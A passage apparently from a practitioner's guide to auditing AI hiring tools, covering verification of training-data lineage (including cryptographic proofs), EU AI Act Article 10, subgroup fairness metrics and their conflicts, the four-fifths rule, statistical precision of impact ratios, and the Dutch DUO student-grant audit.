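None of this proves the tool is unfair to women. To test whether the deletion mattered, the provider could fill in the missing values by a documented method and retrain the model. The auditor could then compare how the two versions score the same applicants.

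### Cryptographic proof

Re-performance requires access to the data, which a provider may refuse to give. Researchers have been trying to replace some of that access with cryptography. The basic tool is a commitment, a value such as a hash that the provider publishes to fix the contents of a dataset or model without revealing them. If the provider later substitutes another dataset, its value won't match the published one.

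A commitment alone doesn't show that the dataset produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check this for large models. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers measure memorisation as

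*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*,

where the loss is a measure of the model's error. If the developer really trained on *d* just before saving the checkpoint, *M* should jump at that point and then slowly fade.

The developer also has to derive the model's starting values and the order of the examples from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single example would change the entire order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. If part of the run looks suspicious, the auditor can retrain that part and compare the results.

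When the auditor tests 1% of the examples, these checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. They describe the tests as heuristics, so passing them is good evidence about the training data but not proof. The auditor also needs full access, which many developers would not allow.

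Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, avoid that problem with zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces anybody who checks it that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. Their system, ZKAudit, works in two stages:

1. The provider publishes commitments to the training data and the finished model, with a proof that training on that data produced that model.
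2. The auditor asks a question that a program can answer, such as whether any training image closely resembles a copyrighted one. The provider runs the program on the committed data or model and publishes the answer with a second proof.

With ZKAudit, a copyright or demographic check cost $108 for an image classifier trained on 1,020 pictures of flowers. A more ambitious audit of a film recommender, which required proving two training runs to see how a change would affect the recommendations, cost $8,456. The researchers compare this with an average of $13 million for a financial audit of an S&P 500 company. But the recommender was a small model, and the provider has to prove every training step, so auditing a large model would cost much more. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its parameters.

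Proofs of training are still slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model. In the paper's own system, which does not cover training, the provider commits to a finished language model, the auditor chooses test data, and the provider proves how well the model does on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor could use this system to compare a model's errors on two groups of people, but it gives no evidence about which data the provider trained on.

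*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start verifying training, because a developer can leave most of the model fixed and train only a small addition. Training is also easier to verify for simpler kinds of model, such as the decision trees that a hiring tool might well use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint while keeping the tree and the data secret.

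Another approach uses secure hardware, which can certify what software a computer is running. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that existing systems certify only the computer's initial state, so they can't show what happened afterwards. Their system also tracks whether the requested operation ran without interference, and ties the result to the operation's inputs and outputs.

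The hiring tool probably doesn't need cryptographic proof if the auditor can see the files, because it has only a few thousand records and retraining the whole model would be quick. Such proof is more useful when the provider refuses access or the model is too big to retrain.

### Showing that the provider used no other data

Suppose the provider states that it trained the tool on its clients' records and nothing else. The auditor can check that the provider used the listed records by testing a sample of them. Checking that the provider used nothing else is much harder, because the auditor doesn't know which other records to test for.

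Choi and colleagues showed this by secretly adding data to one part of a training run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of a different kind, taken from GitHub. The memorisation test detected neither addition because it covers only the data that the developer declared. However, the model's parameters had changed unusually much in that part of the run, and retraining that part exposed the addition. A developer who added a modest amount of data in only a few places would not be caught, so the researchers say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors hidden in the training data.

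*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a developer could also train a model on private data first and then on the approved data. The records of the second stage would be accurate, so checking them alone would not reveal the first. To rule this out, an auditor has to account for every change to the model from a known starting point.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to check data lineage for language models. Their software records a fingerprint of the model before and after every training step and reruns a random 1% of the steps to check them. If the steps are chosen independently, the software has about a 95% chance of rerunning at least one of 300 dishonest steps, but only a 1% chance of rerunning a single dishonest step. In their experiments, the software almost always caught data tampering at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a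 model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

The method's overhead is low enough to be practical, but Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with the part of the software that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. The verifier also needs to see the training data to run the full set of checks, and can check less with only the finished model.

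For the hiring tool, the auditor can retrain the model from the listed records, using the same code and settings. If the result is identical to the deployed file, the provider needed no other data to produce it. With large neural networks, small variations in the hardware usually prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

Even an exact match covers only the provider's own training. If the tool reads CVs with a language model that another company built, the auditor may not know what data that company trained it on. The auditor should then conclude only that the provider added no undeclared data to the model it started with.

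### Why good lineage does not mean good data

The hiring tool's labels come from managers' reviews. Lineage checks can show that the label in the training file is the one the manager entered, but not that the manager was right. If some managers rate women lower than men for the same work, the tool will learn from those ratings even if the data passes every lineage check.

To test whether the labels are valid, the auditor needs evidence beyond the data's lineage. The auditor could have two managers rate the same people independently, or compare the ratings with a less subjective measure, such as sales figures. If women have lower ratings than men with the same sales, the provider has a problem that the auditor could not have found by tracing the data.

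The data may also fail to represent the people the tool will score. Everyone in the training data was hired, but most applicants aren't. Restoring all 750 deleted records would bring women's share back to 40%. Even if that matches the share among an employer's applicants, the women whom past clients hired may differ a lot from the women who apply now. Even well-documented records of warehouse workers would be a poor basis for scoring nurses. Galdon Clavell lists label bias and selection bias as separate sources of error, and asks whether the final dataset represents the population the system is for.

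Cryptography doesn't help with checking data lineage. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit offers no protection against someone who manipulates the data before training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, deals with both lineage and quality. It applies to the data that providers use to train, tune and test high-risk systems, a category that includes tools for filtering job applications. Providers must manage this data in a way that suits the system's purpose. In particular, they have to address:

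- their design choices, how they collected the data and where it came from, including the original purpose of collecting any personal data;
- how they prepared the data, for example by labelling and cleaning it;
- what they assume the data measures, and whether they have enough suitable data;
- biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and what they are doing to detect, prevent and reduce them;
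- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fix them.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The 2024 text allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Without such data, a provider may be unable to tell which groups its cleaning script has removed.

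Under Article 10, the hiring tool's provider should have examined the effect of deleting incomplete rows and should be able to explain why it treats a manager's review as a measure of performance. The article requires the provider to consider where the data came from, but whether it had permission to use the data depends mostly on other law, such as copyright and data protection.

Article 10 sets no figure for "sufficiently representative", so an auditor needs a criterion they can check against evidence. One possible criterion is that no cleaning step may remove more than 10% of any subgroup with at least 100 records unless the provider has documented the reason and tested the effect. The hiring tool would fail because its script removed 26% of the women's records and nobody documented the removal.

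## Subgroup fairness metrics: what each one measures

Even when its data is well documented, the hiring tool may not treat women and men equally, so the auditor compares its results for different subgroups. There are several metrics for this, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

### The metrics and the evidence they need

In each subgroup, the auditor counts the false positives (FP), the false negatives (FN), the true positives (TP), who are suitable people the tool passes, and the true negatives (TN), who are unsuitable people it rejects. The table gives the formulas for a subgroup of *n* applicants. A person's "true outcome" is whether they could do the job well.

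| Metric | Formula | Whose true outcomes the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / *n* | Nobody's |
| Impact ratio | The subgroup's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any subgroup | Nobody's |
| Demographic parity gap | Highest selection rate − lowest selection rate | Nobody's |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Everybody's |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Everybody's |
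| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Those of the people the tool passed |
| Calibration | Suitable people with score *s* / all people with score *s* | Those of people at every score |

Auditors can calculate selection rates without knowing true outcomes, because true positives plus false positives (TP + FP) is the number of people the tool passed. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the demographic parity gap is 10 percentage points.

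The TPR is the share of suitable people the tool passes, and the FPR is the share of unsuitable people it passes. The tool satisfies equalised odds if both rates are the same across subgroups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes equalised odds and demographic parity as among the first criteria defined in the field.

Precision is the share of suitable people among those the system passes. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls equal precision across groups "predictive parity".

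Calibration compares people from different groups who have the same score. Under Chouldechova's definition, if 55% of the men who score 70 are suitable, 55% of the women who score 70 must be too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version in which the score is a probability, so 70% of the people with that score in each group would have to be suitable. A calibrated tool can still have unequal precision. If most of the men above the threshold score around 90 and most of the women around 65, a larger share of the men who pass will be suitable.

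### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Employers rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Suppose the employer in the example hires everyone who passes, and 40 of the 50 men and 32 of the 40 women do well. Precision is 0.8 for both groups. The true positive rates depend on the 50 men and 60 women the tool rejected:

- If 10 of those men and 8 of those women were suitable, the TPR is 40/50 = 0.8 for men and 32/40 = 0.8 for women.
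- If 10 of those men and 24 of those women were suitable, the TPR is still 0.8 for men but only 32/56 ≈ 0.57 for women.

The employer's records look the same in both cases. An auditor who reports a TPR for the hiring tool has therefore either found evidence about the rejected applicants or assumed something about them, and the report should make clear which. Calibration has a similar problem because the employer sees no outcomes for applicants who score below the threshold of 60.

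Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that some measures can't be tested after the fact because the necessary information is missing, and that developers can test more while building a model. That helps less with the hiring tool, because its development data covers only people clients hired. The employer could instead let through a small random sample of low scorers and see how they do. This would probably lead to some bad hires, but few other methods directly show what the tool gets wrong about the people it rejects.

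### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

Four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the four-fifths rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it just meets the threshold, but it would fall to 0.78 if one fewer woman were selected.

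Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. A procedure with adverse impact is considered discriminatory unless the employer validates it, usually by showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. The agencies look at the whole hiring process first. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually don't expect the employer to examine each component, so a biased screening tool could go unnoticed if later interviews offset its effect.

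The rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. US law recognises claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. Such a practice can be unlawful without proof of intent, according to the National Law Review. As Raghavan and Kim describe the procedure, the person suing first shows a disparity, usually with statistics. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the employer can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first step. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Courts generally prefer to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

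The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates. A tool that passes 96% of men and 80% of women has an impact ratio of 0.83, which is above the threshold, but it rejects women five times as often as men.

### Changes in US policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports. The EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

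On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable for unequal outcomes regardless of whether they likely intended to discriminate, and so pressure them to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, plaintiffs must show that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less unequal results.

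The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is still in force, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out that employers remain liable for disparate impact under it and under state and local laws. Epstein Becker Green lists California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Minnesota among the states that allow such claims. It adds that rescinding the guidelines could remove the protection employers now get from validating a test. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that existing civil rights law is one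 of the few tools for holding employers to account when automated systems discriminate.

An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio and compare it with 0.8, but the criterion should state that threshold rather than only require compliance with "the federal guidelines", which may soon no longer be in force.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50% of the applicants are suitable, and in group B 20% are. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The tool has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 for both groups.

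| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and passed (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and passed (FP) | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 450/1,000 = 45% | 240/1,000 = 24% |
| Precision | 400/450 ≈ 0.89 | 160/240 ≈ 0.67 |

The tool satisfies equalised odds exactly, but its precision is much lower for group B, and group B's impact ratio is 24/45 ≈ 0.53, far below the four-fifths threshold.

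The provider could try to fix the impact ratio by passing 450 people from group B. At most 200 of them would be suitable, so precision for that group would be at most 200/450 ≈ 0.44. If the groups were women and men, using a lower threshold for group B to do this would also mean treating applicants differently because of their sex.

Chouldechova gives the equation behind the conflict between precision and error rates. With *p* for the base rate and *PPV* for precision, it can be written as

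*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *TPR*.

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. At a TPR of 0.8, group B's false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.025 to match group A's precision of 0.89.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, the Northpointe score that ProPublica had investigated. ProPublica found that the false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice the rate for white defendants, but Northpointe replied that the score had equal precision for both groups. They could both be right because the groups had different base rates. Among the 6,150 Broward County defendants in the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would require the false positive rate for Black defendants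 to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, three conditions cannot all hold: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of suitable people is the same in each group, and the average score of unsuitable people is the same in each group.

The reason takes only a few lines. Treat the scores as probabilities, and let *y* be the average score of suitable people and *x* the average score of unsuitable people. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score equals its base rate, so

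(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless the tool makes no mistakes (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can approximately hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the tool with human recruiters would not avoid it.

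### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that some of the conflicting metrics matter more than others. If a score of 70 meant different things for men and women, recruiters would have a reason to treat men and women with that score differently. Kleinberg and colleagues regard calibration as crucial for this reason. But they also see the case for equal error rates, because people in the higher-scoring group who don't reoffend have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. They don't recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

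Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in two groups will differ by that amount times the difference in the groups' false positive rates. For example, if the label adds 12 months and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate would serve 2.4 months more on average. If the label led to extra support instead of punishment, the same difference could benefit that group.

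Another reply is that the measured base rates may be wrong. Courts usually observe arrests, not crimes, and the hiring tool's provider observes managers' ratings, not ability. If police arrest one group more readily, or managers underrate women, the measured base rates may differ more than the real ones. Better labels might then reduce the conflict, but auditors seldom have the evidence to say by how much.

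More accurate tools can also narrow the gap in precision. In the example, raising the TPR to 0.95 and cutting the FPR to 0.02 gives a precision of about 0.98 for group A and 0.92 for group B. But the impact ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.42, because a tool that makes fewer mistakes selects people in proportions closer to the base rates. Better prediction therefore doesn't bring selection rates closer together unless the base rates change as well.

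### Fair by sex and by race, but not for both together

A tool can also pass an audit of each attribute separately while treating one combination of them badly. Suppose 400 people apply, and the tool passes these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
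| Black and white applicants | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

The impact ratio is 0.8 by sex and 0.8 by race, so neither comparison falls below the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for Black women is 30/50 = 0.6. If the tool instead passed 60% of Black men and white women but only 20% of Black women and white men, the impact ratio would be exactly 1 by sex and by race.

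The Uniform Guidelines call for records by sex and by racial or ethnic group, not by combinations of the two. An auditor who has each applicant's sex and race can easily check the combinations, but each added attribute multiplies their number. Two sexes, seven racial groups, five age bands and disability status make 140 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 applicants would average about seven people per combination. Ferrara warns that auditors often raise false alarms with numbers this small.

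### Why auditors can't search every subgroup

A subgroup can be defined by only some of the attributes. For each of 20 yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which gives about 3.5 billion possible subgroups. Checking them one by one soon becomes impractical as attributes are added, so the auditor needs a faster way to find the subgroups that the tool treats worst.

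*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) showed that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning. In that problem, a program receives labelled examples and a family of rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels noticeably better than guessing, the program must find a rule that also beats guessing, even if no rule fits perfectly.

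An unfairly treated subgroup helps to predict the tool's decisions. Suppose the tool passes half of all applicants but only 30% of women over 50 who live outside the city. Anyone who guesses "rejected" for those women will be right 70% of the time, which is better than chance. An efficient method for finding such subgroups would therefore also solve the learning problem, and vice versa. Earlier research had shown that the learning problem is intractable in the worst case for several natural families of rules, so the audit is too. The same equivalence holds for false positive rates, which are selection rates among unsuitable people.

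Real data may be easier than the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues found that practical shortcuts can work well on it. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) examines whether well-behaved data makes the problem easier. It considers subgroups made up of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above a cut-off. The search remains hard even if the data follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), but the paper offers a method with guarantees for subgroups whose cut-off is zero.

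An auditor can and should check every subgroup when the list is short, such as every combination of sex and race. In a large family, finding one badly treated subgroup is enough to show a problem, but finding none may only mean that the search shortcut missed one. A report that no subgroup had an impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore useful only if it lists the subgroups the auditor searched and describes the search method.

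### Who chooses the metric

With the right data, an audit can verify that the hiring tool had an impact ratio of at least 0.8, or that its precision differed by less than five points between women and men, but it can't establish that either metric is the right definition of fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A suitable applicant has most reason to care about the true positive rate, and an employer about precision. Someone who thinks past discrimination has held one group back may want equal selection rates even if measured base rates differ.

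The choice of metric depends partly on the law. A US disparate-impact case usually starts with selection rates and then turns to whether the test measures what the job requires, so the impact ratio alone does not decide the case. A single metric can also mislead outside court. A provider could select men carefully and women at random and still achieve an impact ratio of 1. Raghavan and Kim warn that developers may game such metrics when they build a model to satisfy them. Ferrara adds that a tool may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the biases cancel out in the overall rates but individuals are still treated differently.

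The audit report should identify who chose the main metric and its threshold, explain why, and include the other metrics wherever the data allow. If a tool has equal error rates but an impact ratio of 0.53, readers need both results to judge the choice.

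## How precise a measured fairness gap is

If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio of 0.8 describes those 200 applicants exactly. An employer considering buying the tool cares more about the next 200, whose ratio could easily differ even if the tool stays the same. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) therefore treats a fairness gap as a random variable and cites earlier research in which ordinary sampling fluctuation could reverse an audit's conclusion.

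### An interval for the impact ratio

Auditors can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the audit on many new batches of applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's long-run ratio. The calculation uses the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio because the logarithm's errors are roughly symmetrical. The ratio's own errors are lopsided, since it can't fall below zero but can rise without limit.

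Suppose the tool passes women at a long-run rate *p*. Among *n* women, the measured rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A small change in *p* changes ln *p* by about 1/*p* times as much, so the variance of the logarithm is about

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × 1/*p*² = (1 − *p*)/(*np*).

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, and the variances add because the two groups consist of different people. The standard error for the impact ratio *R* is therefore

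SE(ln *R*) = √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)].

In the example, the standard error is √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50) ≈ 0.158. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.31, on either side of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.223. Converting the ends back into ratios gives 0.59 and 1.09. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) offers a formula that works on the ratio directly and would give about 0.55 to 1.05 here. The two methods agree closely when the groups are large.

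The table shows the interval for the same selection rates in groups of different sizes. The last column is for a tool that gives every applicant a 50% chance of passing, whatever their sex.

| People in each group | Women and men who pass | 95% interval | Chance that the even-handed tool has a measured ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 and 10 | 0.40 to 1.60 | 46% |
| 100 | 40 and 50 | 0.59 to 1.09 | 11% |
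| 1,000 | 400 and 500 | 0.73 to 0.88 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 4,000 and 5,000 | 0.78 to 0.83 | Almost zero |

### What this means for a pass mark of 0.8

With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. Even if 50 people in each group passed, the interval would start at 0.76, so an audit of this size could not show that the tool meets the 0.8 mark. With 10,000 people in each group, the interval is narrow but still includes values on both sides of 0.8, because the measured ratio is exactly 0.8.

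In the audit of version 3.2, 85 of 400 women and 165 of 600 men passed, a ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.97. The claim under test covered only those 1,000 applicants, so the measured ratio is enough to show that it is false. The evidence about future applicants is weaker. The tool probably passes women less often than men, since the interval excludes 1, but the long-run ratio may or may not meet the 0.8 threshold, which lies inside the interval.

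When the interval includes 0.8, someone has to decide whether the tool passes. If a tool fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, small samples favour the provider. With 100 people in each group and 50 men passing, the tool would fail only if 27 or fewer women passed. If a tool passes only when the whole interval is above 0.8, many small employers could never pass. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* criticises existing methods for reporting statistics without specifying when to fix the tool, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing. An auditor should set the decision rule and the pass mark before seeing the results.

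The auditor can also work out beforehand how many people the audit needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to do this for several metrics and for groups of unequal size. Suppose the tool really passes 45% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.9. The auditor needs about 1,260 people in each group for an 80% chance that the whole interval will be above 0.8. Extra men can't make up for a shortage of women: if 40 of 100 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men pass, the interval still runs from 0.63 to 1.02.

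In large samples, by contrast, even minor gaps become statistically significant, which is why *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio. If 4,850 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men pass, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio is 0.97. A report should therefore give the ratio and its interval, as well as whether the gap is statistically significant.

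### Small subgroups and many tests

In the earlier example of a tool that looked acceptable when checked separately by sex and by race, 30 of 100 Black women passed, compared with 50 of 100 people in every other group. The ratio is 0.6, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.86. Because that interval includes 0.8, even a gap this large doesn't prove that the long-run ratio is below 0.8.

If a subgroup is very small, an auditor can't conclude that a tool disadvantages it even if the tool rejects every member. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the share of a subgroup that a tool would have to reject to support that conclusion at the 5% level. The hiring tool rejects 75% of all applicants. If it treated a subgroup of ten like everyone else, it would still reject all ten about 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so ten rejections would not be enough. For a subgroup of eleven, the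 probability falls to 4.2%, which is below the 5% threshold.

Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a gap when there is none. Two sexes and seven racial groups make 14 combinations, and 14 independent tests have a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure will differ somewhat, because tests that share a comparison group aren't independent. The impact ratio adds to the problem because it compares every group with the one that has the highest pass rate. When there are many small groups, that rate is probably high partly by luck, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

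### Remedies and their costs

The simplest correction for multiple tests is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 14 tests, each gap must then be significant at about the 0.36% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% at most. However, the auditor misses more real gaps. The interval for 40 of 100 against 50 of 100 widens to between 0.50 and 1.27, and the auditor needs about 80% more people to be as likely to detect a given gap. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an alternative by Cherian and Candès, who set bounds for many subgroups at once using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the audit's own data to see how much the estimates vary. When subgroups overlap, this method can miss fewer real gaps than dividing the 5%.

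Pooling makes groups larger by combining months, employers or subgroups. It is easy to explain, but it can hide the differences the auditor is looking for, such as the low pass rate of Black women in the example. Pooling employers with different thresholds produces an average that may not describe any of them.

Bayesian shrinkage pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the overall rate, especially when the subgroup is small. Suppose the tool passes 25% of all applicants but only 1 of 10 in some subgroup. If the auditor gives the overall rate the weight of 30 extra applicants, the subgroup's estimate becomes (1 + 7.5)/(10 + 30) ≈ 21%. With the same weight, the estimate for a subgroup in which 100 of 1,000 pass would be 10.4%. Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also makes real discrimination against a small group look milder, and the result depends on the weight the auditor chooses. *The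 Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* accepts that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate, but prefers confidence intervals because they allow a kind of statistical and ethical evaluation that Bayesian estimates do not.

An auditor can also search one set of applicants for suspicious gaps and then test only those gaps on a new set. This takes longer but is probably the best option when a tool handles many applicants. For groups that are still too small to test, the auditor should report the raw counts and state that they are inconclusive.

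### When nobody recorded the groups

All these calculations require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Many organisations never collect this information, in which case an auditor can ask people directly, infer their groups, or link the records to official statistics.

Asking people for their demographic group lets them describe themselves, but some won't answer, perhaps because they fear the employer will use the answer against them. If the people who decline fare differently from the rest, the measured ratio will be wrong, though the auditor can calculate worst-case bounds to show how far off it could be.

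Inference usually relies on names and addresses. A common US method starts with census figures on the race of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts them for where the applicant lives. To simplify to two groups, suppose 60% of people with that surname are Black and 40% are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 60:40 to 180:40, a probability of 82%.

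Random errors in such labels make a gap look smaller. Suppose the tool passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 375 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the auditor mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other, 475 of the 1,000 people labelled white will pass, and 400 of the 1,000 labelled Black. The measured ratio is 0.84, so a tool that fails a threshold of 0.8 appears to meet it.

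Real errors are rarely random. Addresses are most informative in segregated areas, so the method may correctly identify Black applicants who live there but not those who live elsewhere. If the tool also favours people from richer, more mixed areas, the measured gap may be larger than the real one. Surnames can also mislead, such as when people have taken a spouse's name. A larger sample doesn't correct these errors, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

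Linking records avoids the guesswork if a national statistics office already holds the information. The office matches the audited organisation's records with its own and returns counts for each group. The auditor has to accept the office's categories and, often, rounded counts.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. To find students who falsely claimed to, it used a simple points system based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Staff chose whom to check from the resulting list, and an outside firm visited those students. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. That share is striking, but students who hire a lawyer may not be typical.

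DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation, to investigate. The foundation's initial report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), could not measure bias by migration background because it had no data on students' origins. It used random samples of 387 students from 2014 and 293 from 2017 to test whether the points system made sense. The samples gave too little support for using age or type of education, and supported using distance only for some categories. Misuse rates in the samples were 3.6% and 3.8%, or about 14 and 11 students, far too few to compare by origin.

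The accounting firm PwC, working for the education ministry, used migration statistics by postcode and found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the points system would justify. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the evidence still consisted of surnames and estimates when the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024.

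In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied group-level data on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compared the make-up of the student population at each stage of the process, using figures for 2014. A student is defined here as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
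|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk under the points system | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to receive a high-risk label, 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. The points system didn't use origin, but two of its criteria acted as proxies for it. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those at the lowest vocational level and 13.2% of those at university, and they more often lived close to their parents. Age had the opposite effect, because the system gave younger students more points.

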